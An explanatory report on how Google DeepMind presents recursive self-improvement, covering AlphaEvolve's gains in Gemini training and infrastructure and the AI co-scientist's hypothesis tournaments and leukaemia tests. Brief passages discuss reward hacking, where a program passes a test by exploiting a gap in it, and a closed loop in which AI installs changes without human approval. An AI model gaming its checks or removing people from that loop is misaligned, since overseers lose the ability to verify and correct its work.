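# How Google DeepMind presents self-improving AI and AI-accelerated science

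## Google DeepMind, its discovery systems and what recursive self-improvement means

Google DeepMind is the main artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. It develops Gemini, the family of general-purpose models behind Google's chatbot and the AI features of its search engine, and more specialised systems that make discoveries in biology, mathematics and computer science. Since 2025 it has presented some of these systems as early steps toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more with the next generation. In November 2026 its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called that process a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

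Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, has called recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the AI industry's record capital spending, Efrati reported in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*.

### Three degrees of self-improvement

The fullest definition of recursive self-improvement from inside Google DeepMind is in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long study of how AI might develop beyond human level. The paper defines it as AI facilitating its own research and development, which leads to better systems that can facilitate it further. It adds that the "self" is purely structural. A model that helps engineers train its successor fits the definition, even if it never rewrites itself.

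Recursive self-improvement can refer to very different arrangements, so people discussing it can easily misunderstand each other. In the weakest, researchers use AI as a tool. They ask a model to write code, plan an experiment or find a bug, and they decide what to do with the answer.

In a stronger form of self-improvement, AI improves one component of its own training. One example is a kernel, a small, heavily used piece of low-level code, such as the code that multiplies matrices on a chip. People choose the kernel, write the test that a new version has to pass, and decide whether to use the best version, but AI runs the search without them. The process becomes recursive if the faster kernel helps train the next model and that model is better at finding kernels, though people still make those decisions.

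The strongest form of recursive self-improvement is a closed loop, in which the AI picks the problems, runs the experiments, judges the results and installs the changes without a person choosing, checking or approving the steps.

Genewein and colleagues think that weak, non-autonomous loops are "arguably already at play". Their examples include everyday help with research code, automated searches for better neural network designs, automated tuning of training settings and AI-assisted chip design. They treat full autonomy as a possibility and associate it with the most dramatic scenarios, in which the rate of progress keeps rising as AI improves.

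Journalists use the term more loosely. Efrati defines it as AI that can automatically create better versions of itself, which sounds like a closed loop. The News International describes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is the tool end of the scale. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) uses the term for models that keep learning after their training has finished, which is a different research problem. So a claim that recursive self-improvement is under way means little until one knows which degree the speaker has in mind.

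The process might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or artificial superintelligence (ASI). AGI is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. People differ on how capable it must be, and Genewein and colleagues set a fairly low threshold, the level of the median person on most such tasks. They use ASI to mean a system more capable than large organisations of people. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The comparison limits the experts to 2010 technology because, with unlimited tools and time, they could build an ASI and let it solve the problem.

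Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets two critical capability levels for AI research. A critical capability level is a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. A model reaches the acceleration level once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

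Neither threshold is the same as a closed loop. A laboratory could cross the acceleration level with people still approving every change, since the definition concerns only the pace of progress. The company may also use information about its own pace of work as evidence here. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, whereas a determined attacker might well put more effort into, say, getting a model's help with a cyber attack.

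### From games to Gemini

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, according to Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy, a video game developer and a neuroscientist. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, he recalled that the business plan was to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. The investors who heard it were confused, he said, "But we really meant it." Solving intelligence meant building AGI, which he wanted to use above all on the big questions of science and medicine.

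Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. ITPro's article *Demis Hassabis* reported at the time that Hassabis would lead the combined unit.

The laboratory began with games. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that games are self-contained, have clear objectives and let a program practise many times over. The first was Pong, the 1970s table tennis game, which the program had to learn using only the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen. For months it lost every match 21–0. Then it won a point, then many, and the same approach went on to other Atari games. Go came next, and Hassabis says that work on protein structure began as soon as the team returned from its 2016 Go match in Seoul. He saw the two problems as alike because each has far too many possibilities to search through, so a neural network has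 to learn which ones are worth trying.

The systems that matter for the rest of the story are these:

- AlphaGo (2016) beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, with strategies that professionals had not seen before.
- AlphaFold (begun in 2016, published in its best-known version in 2021) predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its sequence of amino acids.
- AlphaTensor (2022) treated matrix multiplication as a game and searched for procedures that need fewer steps.
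- FunSearch (2023) had a language model write programs that look for new mathematical constructions.
- AlphaProof (2024) produces formal proofs, written in a language in which a computer checks every step.
- The AI co-scientist (2025) is a group of Gemini-based agents that propose, criticise and rank scientific hypotheses.
- AlphaEvolve (2025) is an evolutionary coding agent, in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs and the best-scoring versions seed the next round; one of its products sped up part of Gemini's own training.
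- Gemini 4 (2026) is the current generation of the general-purpose models, with four versions out by 18 November.

Most of these systems have an easy and reliable way to tell a good answer from a bad one. In Go, the rules determine who has won. AlphaFold's predictions could be compared with about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over some fifty years. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve depend on an automated evaluator, a program that scores each candidate solution without human judgement, and a proof checker does a similar job for AlphaProof. The co-scientist is an exception, because no program can score a biological hypothesis the way it can time a piece of code, and somebody eventually has to test the hypothesis in a laboratory. Gemini has no single score either, because people use it for almost anything.

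Genewein and colleagues describe FunSearch and AlphaEvolve as a concrete form of "algorithmic self-improvement". They see AlphaEvolve, the co-scientist and similar systems from other groups as signs that loops with less human involvement may be possible soon.

Four people speak for the company in most of what follows. Hassabis led it until August 2026 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. Many of the company's warnings about competition between AI laboratories come from him. Legg, a co-founder, is the last-named author of *From AGI to ASI* and helped devise the formal measure of intelligence that its definitions draw on. Pushmeet Kohli has led the company's work on AI for science, which produced most of the discovery systems. Kavukcuoglu has been at DeepMind since its early days. He started its deep learning team and led the work on DQN, which learned to play Atari games,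 and on WaveNet, which generates speech.

### The change of leadership in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu, who had been chief technology officer, took over running the laboratory, including Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app. He is a senior vice president and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

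In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis gave staff the official reasons. Pichai wrote that they had long discussed a role in which Hassabis could give his full attention to the future of AGI. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close and that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture".

The company was having a difficult year. Its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late. In a single week in June, Google had lost Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, to Anthropic. Jeff Dean, the laboratory's chief scientist, announced his own departure on the same day as the reshuffle. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Dean and three colleagues were founding Discovery Loop, with Alphabet among its first investors, to automate research in machine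 learning, science and engineering, the kind of work this report covers.

Accounts of why Hassabis stepped back differ. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with his thinking, who said that nobody had pushed him out and that he had found little satisfaction in being a technology executive. *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* (Peers) says the news meant little, because Kavukcuoglu already ran the laboratory day to day.

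Three employees, all engineers, told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that power was moving from London, where DeepMind began, to Google's headquarters in California, and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. Kavukcuoglu works in California. A Google spokesperson disputed this account, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the laboratory would keep its research autonomy. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), outsiders tended to see the leadership change as a judgment on Google's position in the AI race, though Google did not attribute the change to delayed models and said that Dean's exit was unconnected.

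The best-supported claim is that the handover was gradual. Hassabis wrote in his note that Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues had been in charge of Gemini "for a while", and one of the engineers also described reporting lines moving away from Hassabis over time. It is less clear whether the delays hastened the last step, because the people who think so are anonymous and the company has an obvious interest in denying it.

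The reported cause of the delays matters more to the question of self-improvement than the motive for the reshuffle. The engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed a failure to prioritize coding, and a Google spokesperson conceded that the company needed to improve there. Albergotti put Google's models about six months behind the best at coding. Much of AI research is writing and testing code, so a laboratory whose models code poorly gets less help from them in building the next ones. Kavukcuoglu's job was to catch up. When he credited recursive self-improvement in November, he was also explaining a recovery he was responsible for, which is a reason to look for evidence beyond his word.

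### What is in dispute

Hardly anyone doubts that AI now helps Google DeepMind build AI. People disagree about how significant that help is, and they differ on four points.

Four questions remain open. The first is how new the discoveries are. A program that beats a published record may have found an original idea, or it may have recombined known ones faster than people had tried to. The second is whether the gains add up, since a large saving on one component can make little difference to the time it takes to produce a better model. The third is whether success on problems with an automated evaluator carries over to open research, where it is often unclear what a good result would look like or even which question to ask. The fourth is whether humans will stay in charge of the loop once their checking becomes the slowest part of it and competitors are tempted to skip it.

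## AlphaEvolve and the claim that AI already improves its own training

AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's best evidence that AI already improves part of its own training. It runs on Gemini, and by May 2025 it had found a faster way to do one of the calculations in Gemini's training, which shortened the training by about 1%. How much this proves depends on what AlphaEvolve did without human help and on how good the existing code was.

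### FunSearch and what AlphaEvolve added

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues presented in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). FunSearch works on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. A language model writes candidate programs, and an automated evaluator runs each one and scores the result. Language models often write plausible code that is wrong, but this does little harm in FunSearch because the evaluator discards programs that run too long or give an invalid answer.

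One of the problems was to find large cap sets. A cap set is a set of points on a grid, with three positions along each dimension, in which no three points lie in a line. The researchers wrote most of the program, which started with an empty set and kept adding the highest-priority point that did not complete a line. The language model wrote only the short function that set the priorities. At first this function treated every point alike. Each prompt then showed the model two earlier versions, the weaker one first, and asked for the next version. FunSearch eventually found a function that produced a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, more than anyone had found before.

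The language model never changed. Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew about a million samples from Codey, a fast coding model from Google. They found that the results depended little on which model they used, as long as it had been trained on enough code. That would be a problem for recursive self-improvement, because the process cannot build on itself if a better model does not make better discoveries.

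In the white paper that introduced the newer system, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can change | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Time to test a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many AI chips at once |
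| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Information in the prompt | Earlier solutions only | Also scores, instructions and background material |
| Benefit from a stronger language model | None | Better results |
| Scores it can improve at once | One | Several |

AlphaEvolve does better with a stronger model, so an improvement to Gemini can in principle make AlphaEvolve better too.

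AlphaEvolve also works on a wider range of problems than FunSearch. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, counted four mathematical problems on which FunSearch had succeeded. For AlphaEvolve he counted thirteen, plus matrix multiplication and some of Google's own engineering problems. In Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, the physicist Mario Krenn pointed out that most earlier successes of AI in science, such as AlphaFold, came from systems that people had built by hand for a single task.

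### How AlphaEvolve works

A person starts the process by adding two comments to the code to mark where AlphaEvolve may make changes. Everything outside the marks stays as it is. The marked code has to run, but it can be very crude. The person also writes the evaluator, a function that takes a candidate program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. If the task is to find the largest graph with some property, the evaluator runs the candidate, checks that its graph has the property and returns the graph's size. For other tasks, the evaluator may have to train a neural network and measure how well it performs.

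AlphaEvolve then draws a program from its database as the parent, along with some others as inspiration. It puts their code and scores into a prompt with instructions to improve the parent. Users can add equations, snippets of code or research papers. A language model also writes some of the instructions, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate database.

Two Gemini models answer the prompts. In 2025 these were Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast and so supplies many candidates, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is slower but sometimes produces a much better one. They normally return edits instead of a complete program. Each edit gives a passage to find and the passage to replace it with. Novikov and colleagues use a small piece of machine learning research, a change to a program that trains an image classifier, only to show this format. The model's reply includes a comment that the network has only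 three blocks of layers, and edits that add three more and switch to a training method that discourages large weights.

AlphaEvolve then tests the candidates. The user can arrange the tests in order of difficulty, so that a candidate reaches the ones that take more computing only if it does well on the earlier ones. Some qualities, such as a program's simplicity, are hard to write into an evaluator, and a language model can grade those separately. AlphaEvolve needs relatively few candidates, so it can use around 100 hours of computing to test each one.

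The candidates go into the database with their scores. If AlphaEvolve kept only the highest scorers, the programs would soon all look alike, and it might lose ideas in weaker programs that would be useful later. The database therefore combines two older methods. One divides the programs into separate populations, or "islands", as FunSearch did. The other, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each kind, where kinds might differ in length or complexity. Novikov and colleagues also found that using several scores often improved results even on the one score they cared about, perhaps because programs that do well by different measures have different structures, which adds variety.

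The loop then starts again with a new parent, without anyone approving the individual edits.

Defining what counts as better can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months uncovering constraints they had not stated and adjusting the scoring to guide AlphaEvolve toward valid solutions. Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that most of its mathematical experiments could be set up in hours. Both could be right, since starting a first run is much easier than getting an answer that a mathematician wants.

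### Which parts matter

Novikov and colleagues tested the design with ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a system to see how much worse it does. They used two mathematical tasks: finding procedures that multiply matrices in fewer steps, and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one.

On both tasks, the researchers tried removing evolution, so that the language model received the same starting program every time, and removing the background material from the prompt. On the matrix task, they made three more changes, one at a time. They stopped AlphaEvolve from evolving its own instructions, let it change only one part of the program instead of the whole file, and replaced the mixture of models with a single small one. Every change made the average results over three runs significantly worse.

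The result with the small model is their main evidence that AlphaEvolve improves as its language model does. This evidence is fairly weak. It comes from a single task and compares a small model with a mixture of small and large ones, so it does not show how much a new generation of Gemini would add. The ablations also did not cover any of the engineering problems, including the one that affected Gemini's training.

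### The kernel that trains Gemini

Training a large model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The matrices are too big for a chip to handle at once, so the kernel divides them into smaller blocks, or tiles. Suppose both matrices have 4,096 rows and columns. With tiles of 512 by 512, the chip does 512 small multiplications and adds up the results. With tiles of 1,024 by 1,024, it does only 64, but each is larger.

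In mathematical terms, the chip calculates each block of the product *C* = *AB* as

*C*<sub>IJ</sub> = Σ<sub>K</sub> *A*<sub>IK</sub> *B*<sub>KJ</sub>,

where I, J and K number the tiles. Changing the tile size changes how the chip groups the work, but the product is the same.

The speed can differ a great deal, though. Larger tiles reduce the data the chip has to move, but they have to fit in its small, fast memory. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices, the design of the chip's multiplication unit, the memory that neighbouring operations need, and the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip.

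Engineers had two ways to choose a tile size. They could have a program test many sizes for each matrix shape, but it had to start again whenever the shape changed, which interrupted research. Or they could write a heuristic, a rule that takes any shape and returns a tile size. A good heuristic works for untested shapes, but writing one by hand takes a deep understanding of both the kernel and the chip.

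Google already had an expert-designed heuristic for picking the tile size, and AlphaEvolve's task was to find a better one. It could change this heuristic but not the multiplication itself, so a bad candidate could slow training but not make the results wrong.

The team automatically collected the shapes that the kernel's users were working with and split them in half. AlphaEvolve worked on the first half. The evaluator ran each candidate on real Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Google's AI chips, and timed the kernel. The team used the second half to check that the new heuristic also worked on shapes not used in the search.

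The new heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' version, and Novikov and colleagues report that this cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 4 or 5% of training time. Novikov told VentureBeat that the 1% was an end-to-end saving and that the team looks for critical pieces where a speedup will have the most impact.

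AlphaEvolve also saved engineers' time, though the company has given different figures: several months of work cut to days in the white paper, and weeks cut to days in the announcement. Google put the heuristic into production. Kavukcuoglu, who credited recursive self-improvement in November 2026, had known its best-documented example from early on, since Novikov and colleagues thank him, among others, for reviewing this part of the work.

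This is good evidence for a narrow claim. Novikov and colleagues used real chips, kept the test shapes separate from the training shapes, and compared the result with experts' work instead of a weak starting point. They do not explain how they arrived at the 1%. They may have compared whole training runs or calculated it from the kernel's share of the work.

### Scheduling, chips and attention

The white paper describes three other uses of AlphaEvolve on Google's infrastructure. The largest saving came from the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while it still has processors free, or the reverse, which leaves the rest unusable. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already suggested that FunSearch's work on bin packing, the problem of fitting items into containers, might help with scheduling. Google DeepMind applied an early version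 of AlphaEvolve to scheduling, starting from the rule that Google was using.

The rule it found fits on one line. For each machine, let *c* be the share of the free processors that the job would take up, and *m* the share of the free memory. The machine's score is

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

and the scheduler favours machines with higher scores. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two are smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so they favour machines on which the job uses processors and memory in balance.

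A job might need 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −3, because *c* and *m* are both 0.5. A machine with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free has more room but scores −5.8, because the job would use half of its free processors and only a tenth of its free memory. The job goes to the first machine because its score is higher.

The team developed the rule on a simulator that used records from Google's data centres and tested it on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen. After Google introduced it everywhere, measurements showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. By May 2025 it had been running for more than a year. The team had also considered using deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to do the scheduling. They preferred AlphaEvolve's rule because it performed better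 and engineers could read it, predict what it would do and fix it.

The second use was in chip design. AlphaEvolve worked on an arithmetic circuit in the part of the TPU that multiplies matrices, which engineers had already optimised heavily, and found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers checked the change, and Google included it in an upcoming chip. Novikov and colleagues give no figure for the saving, and they say that design software used later in the process independently found the same improvement. The result was a useful demonstration, but the chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve.

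AlphaEvolve also sped up attention, the central calculation in the transformer networks behind most language models, by editing low-level code that a compiler had already optimised and that people do not normally edit. The attention kernel became 32% faster ("up to" 32.5% in the Google DeepMind announcement), and the steps before and after it became 15% faster. These figures are for one configuration of one model that Google runs on graphics processors to answer users' requests, so they do not show any improvement in training. The evaluator compared each candidate with the original code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

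In a later project, *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to speed up a method of computing on data without decrypting it. Within 24 hours on 100 TPUs, AlphaEvolve made one central operation 2.5 times as fast as the best human-written version. Two operations in another encryption scheme became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. The biggest single gain came from deleting an unnecessary conversion between number formats, which nearly halved the remaining running time of the first operation.

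Gorantala and colleagues steered AlphaEvolve toward better implementations rather than new algorithms. They worried about reward hacking, in which a program scores well by exploiting a gap in the test instead of doing the task. For the first scheme, their evaluator therefore encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate on them, decrypted the output and compared it with the right answer. A programmer still reviews the best version before it goes into the library. Software that could show the old and new code always do the same thing would reduce the need for review, but the team describes this as an unsolved research problem.

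### What the company claimed in 2025

AlphaEvolve's developers openly linked it to self-improvement. In the white paper's abstract, Novikov and colleagues write that it "accelerated the training of the LLM underpinning AlphaEvolve itself" (an LLM is a large language model). In the main text, they call the kernel a novel instance of Gemini optimising its own training process. The announcement makes the same point in its third paragraph, but does not use the term "recursive self-improvement".

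In the white paper, Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve can make its own infrastructure and future versions of its language models more efficient, but that the gains are "moderate" and each round of improvement takes months. They say the system's main limitation is that it needs an automated evaluator. Novikov presented the same requirement to VentureBeat as a strength, because clear evaluators give fast and reliable feedback.

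The AlphaEvolve white paper also suggests a more ambitious loop. AlphaEvolve gets better answers out of Gemini than Gemini gives on its own, but Gemini does not learn from them. Researchers could train the next Gemini on those answers, a technique known as distillation. That would probably improve the next AlphaEvolve too. The paper described this as a natural next step, which the team had not taken.

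A faster kernel is a weaker form of self-improvement than distillation. It reduces the compute needed for training, but the resulting model is no more capable unless the company uses the saved compute for more training or experiments. Novikov and colleagues measured the saving, and their ablations somewhat support the idea that better models make AlphaEvolve better. They do not report a complete cycle, in which a model trained with the faster kernel then improved its successor's training.

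Outsiders could not check much of this at the time. Davis noted that researchers had access to FunSearch, but nobody outside Google could use or study AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mentions open-source imitations that followed, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. These let outsiders study the method, but not the results inside Google.

### From research project to product

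By the following spring, Google DeepMind was making broader claims. *AlphaEvolve* (2026), its update of 7 May, reported that the system had gone from pilot testing to a core part of Google's infrastructure, and that engineers regularly used it in designing the next TPUs. It had taken two days instead of months to find better rules for what to keep in a cache, a small store of frequently needed data. It had also cut the extra data that Spanner, Google's database, writes for each request by 20%. New compiler strategies had reduced the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%.

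Jeff Dean, then the laboratory's chief scientist, said in the update that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of TPUs. Dean called this an example of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". His description is hard to reconcile with the 2025 circuit, in which AlphaEvolve made a simple change that other software also found. Dean may have meant a different circuit, but the update includes no measurements for it.

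The update also reports results in science. AlphaEvolve improved DeepConsensus, a Google model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, cutting errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It raised the share of power-grid problems for which a neural network could find a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. The circuits it produced for Google's Willow quantum processor had a tenth of the error of earlier circuits optimised by conventional methods. Mathematicians had also used it to work on open problems.

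In the first two cases AlphaEvolve improved another AI model, which is closer to ordinary AI research than choosing tile sizes. But those models read DNA and plan power grids rather than write code for AlphaEvolve, so improving them does not improve AlphaEvolve. Kohli and Vahdat report in *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems* that the power-grid result comes from simulations.

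The language about self-improvement became looser between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 the claim was that AlphaEvolve had shortened the training of its own language model. In 2026 the Google DeepMind team wrote that the next breakthroughs would come from algorithms that can "learn, evolve and optimize themselves", and Kohli and Vahdat promised to bring "self-improving algorithms" to more real-world problems. Strictly speaking, AlphaEvolve improves a scheduling rule, which then stays fixed and does not improve itself. The phrase fits a program's progress during a search, but it does not indicate whether Gemini is getting better at building Gemini.

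The company also added no new figures for Gemini's training. When Google Cloud offered AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) repeated the 23% and 1% figures in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* as evidence that it worked. The May 2026 update has no newer figure. It lists neural network components, synthetic data and safety measures for frontier models among AlphaEvolve's uses, but gives no results for them. The company may have had reasons to keep such results private, but the public evidence that AlphaEvolve speeds up Gemini's training is still the kernel from 2025.

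On 9 July 2026 Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that a customer has to supply a starting program and an evaluator. The evaluator runs on the customer's own systems and sends the scores back to Google. Google Cloud's documentation, *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, adds that the starting program, which AlphaEvolve then tries to improve, should already work correctly.

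The launch post comes with a long list of customer results. All of them are vendor claims: the customers supplied them, Google chose which ones to publish, and the post was there to sell the product. Some of the main ones are:

- Klarna, a payments company, said that it had doubled the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality. The search took three weeks and covered nearly 6,000 candidate programs.
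- Schrödinger, which makes software for drug discovery, reported that its models of the forces between atoms trained and ran about four times as fast.
- FM Logistic reported warehouse routes 10.4% more efficient than those from a system it had already optimised.
- JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, reported an improvement of 15–20% in the performance of its software.
- The advertising group WPP reported gains in prediction accuracy, which Google gave as 10% in May and as 5–10%, depending on the use, in July.

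Klarna's result is the closest parallel to the Gemini kernel, because AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of a large model there. The improvement is far bigger than 1%, but that may be mainly because Klarna's training code had more room for improvement. Google's engineers had spent years on Gemini's training code, and the post does not explain how well Klarna had optimised its own.

Other claims need more caution. A laboratory at Old Dominion University reported that AlphaEvolve had rediscovered a model of ageing from the 1990s with no prior knowledge of the research on it, but Gemini's training data very probably included some of that research. The chip company Substrate used AlphaEvolve to speed up its simulations of chip manufacturing, but its chief executive, James Proud, said that AlphaEvolve had shown the potential of AI models "to design their future selves, all the way down to the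 atoms".

Some customers also use "closed loop" to mean something narrower than self-improvement. Oak Ridge National Laboratory described the system it built around its Frontier supercomputer as a "closed-loop evaluation architecture", which means that test results go back to AlphaEvolve automatically. People still chose the task and the tests. Dmitrii Batkovich, a director of engineering at JetBrains, said that engineers there still own "the benchmark, review, and release decision" and that AlphaEvolve narrows the search.

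Google has since extended this kind of work to teams of AI agents. In November 2026, Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity's /teamwork* reported results from such teams in systems software, machine learning engineering, mathematics and chemistry. Human experts took part in all of the reported work.

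## The AI co-scientist and the claim that AI speeds up science

AlphaEvolve needs a program that can score its answers, and most of science has no such program. Google built the AI co-scientist to help in those areas. It uses Gemini to propose and judge hypotheses, but the final test is in a laboratory. Researchers have tested its ideas on leukaemia, liver scarring and the spread of genes between bacteria. The results were good in all three cases, but the tests were small, and the system's ideas can speed up science only if researchers have time to test them.

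### Hassabis's case for AI as a tool

Hassabis has always given science as his main reason for building AI. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, he said physics was his favourite subject at school, but that there were too many big questions to tackle in one lifetime. So he decided to build tools that would help the best experts in every field make faster progress.

AlphaFold is Hassabis's model for how AI can speed up science. An average protein could fold into roughly 10<sup>300</sup> shapes, and AlphaFold can predict a plausible one in seconds. Google DeepMind used it on all 200 million proteins known to science and released the results for free. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that about three million researchers now use them.

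*AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) lists what makes a problem suitable for today's AI. The problem should have a vast number of possible answers, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn which answers are promising, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. Hassabis prefers "root node" problems, whose solutions open up new branches of research. Most questions in biology lack a clear objective. Hassabis also thinks the hardest part of science is asking the right question, which AI cannot yet do.

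The company links this work to self-improvement through the research process that both share. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes discovery as a cycle in which scientists have ideas, criticise them and refine them. AI researchers follow the same cycle when they propose a change to a model's training, try it and keep it if it helps. A system that is good at this process in biology might therefore be good at it in AI research.

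The cycle may even be easier to automate in AI research than in biology, where someone has to do lab work such as growing cells. AI experiments are usually computations, so a system that proposes one can often run it too.

### How the co-scientist works

Google first described the system in February 2025. The journal version, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, May 2026), reports on the system's design and the laboratory tests.

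A scientist starts by describing a research goal in ordinary language, along with any constraints, such as which experimental methods are available. A supervisor agent breaks the goal into tasks and shares out the computing power. The other agents are also versions of Gemini, each with its own instructions:

1. The generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists.
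2. The reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer and checks whether each hypothesis is plausible and new.
3. The proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, so that the system keeps exploring different ones.
4. The ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and chooses a winner each time.
5. The evolution agent refines and combines the hypotheses that are doing best, and the new versions join the tournament.
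6. The meta-review agent looks for patterns in the wins and losses, passes advice to the other agents and writes the final proposal.

The ranking agent's tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If hypotheses A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>).

The winner of each comparison gains points and the loser drops some, and the change is larger when the result is unexpected. A hypothesis with a 200-point lead has about a 76% chance of winning. The tournament replaces AlphaEvolve's automated evaluator, but its results rest only on the ranking agent's judgment.

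The scientist can step in at any point to add an idea, criticise one or change direction. According to Nature Asia (2026), both Google's team and the developers of Robin, a similar system described in the same journal on the same day, stress that a scientist would always be involved.

Gottweis and colleagues write that the feedback between agents enables "recursive self-improvement", but they use the term loosely. The hypotheses improve during a run, but Gemini does not change. The meta-review agent's advice is only text that the other agents read. Gottweis and colleagues expect a better model to improve the co-scientist, but they do not report that the co-scientist's ideas have improved Gemini.

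### How good is the system's own judgement?

Gottweis and colleagues ran the co-scientist on 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine. They divided each run into ten equal parts and found that the hypotheses from later parts had higher Elo ratings, with no sign of levelling off. They also removed or changed individual agents. Without access to search tools, the reflection agent let through ideas that seemed new but were implausible. Asking the ranking agent to stage a debate made its choices better and less dependent on which hypothesis came first in the prompt.

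The rising ratings are weaker evidence than they seem because they reflect Gemini's judgments, which could favor the later hypotheses for being more detailed or better written rather than more likely to be true. The same doubt applies to a comparison on 15 difficult goals set by seven biomedical experts, in which the co-scientist eventually earned higher ratings than the experts' own best guesses and other AI models. Two of those models, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek-R1, came fairly close with much less computing.

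The experts also judged the results for 11 of the goals. They ranked answers from the co-scientist and three ordinary models from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), without knowing which system had produced which answer. The co-scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36. This is a narrow lead, since the average across the four systems is 2.5, and 11 goals are too few to conclude much from it. The experts also gave the co-scientist's ideas the highest scores for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09).

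So the case for the co-scientist rests mainly on what happened in laboratories.

### Old drugs for leukaemia

Gottweis and colleagues first tested the co-scientist by having it look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. They chose this task, known as drug repurposing, as the simplest of their three because the list of possible answers is limited. The co-scientist made many predictions, specialists picked the most promising, and a laboratory tested those on leukaemia cells.

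In the results released in 2025, three of five drugs that already had some evidence behind them reduced the survival of leukaemia cells. The team also tested three candidates with no earlier evidence against this cancer, and one, an experimental compound called KIRA6, worked in three leukaemia cell lines. The journal version adds drug combinations that worked better together than their separate effects would predict. Gottweis and colleagues report that the treatments killed cancer cells selectively, at concentrations that would make sense in patients.

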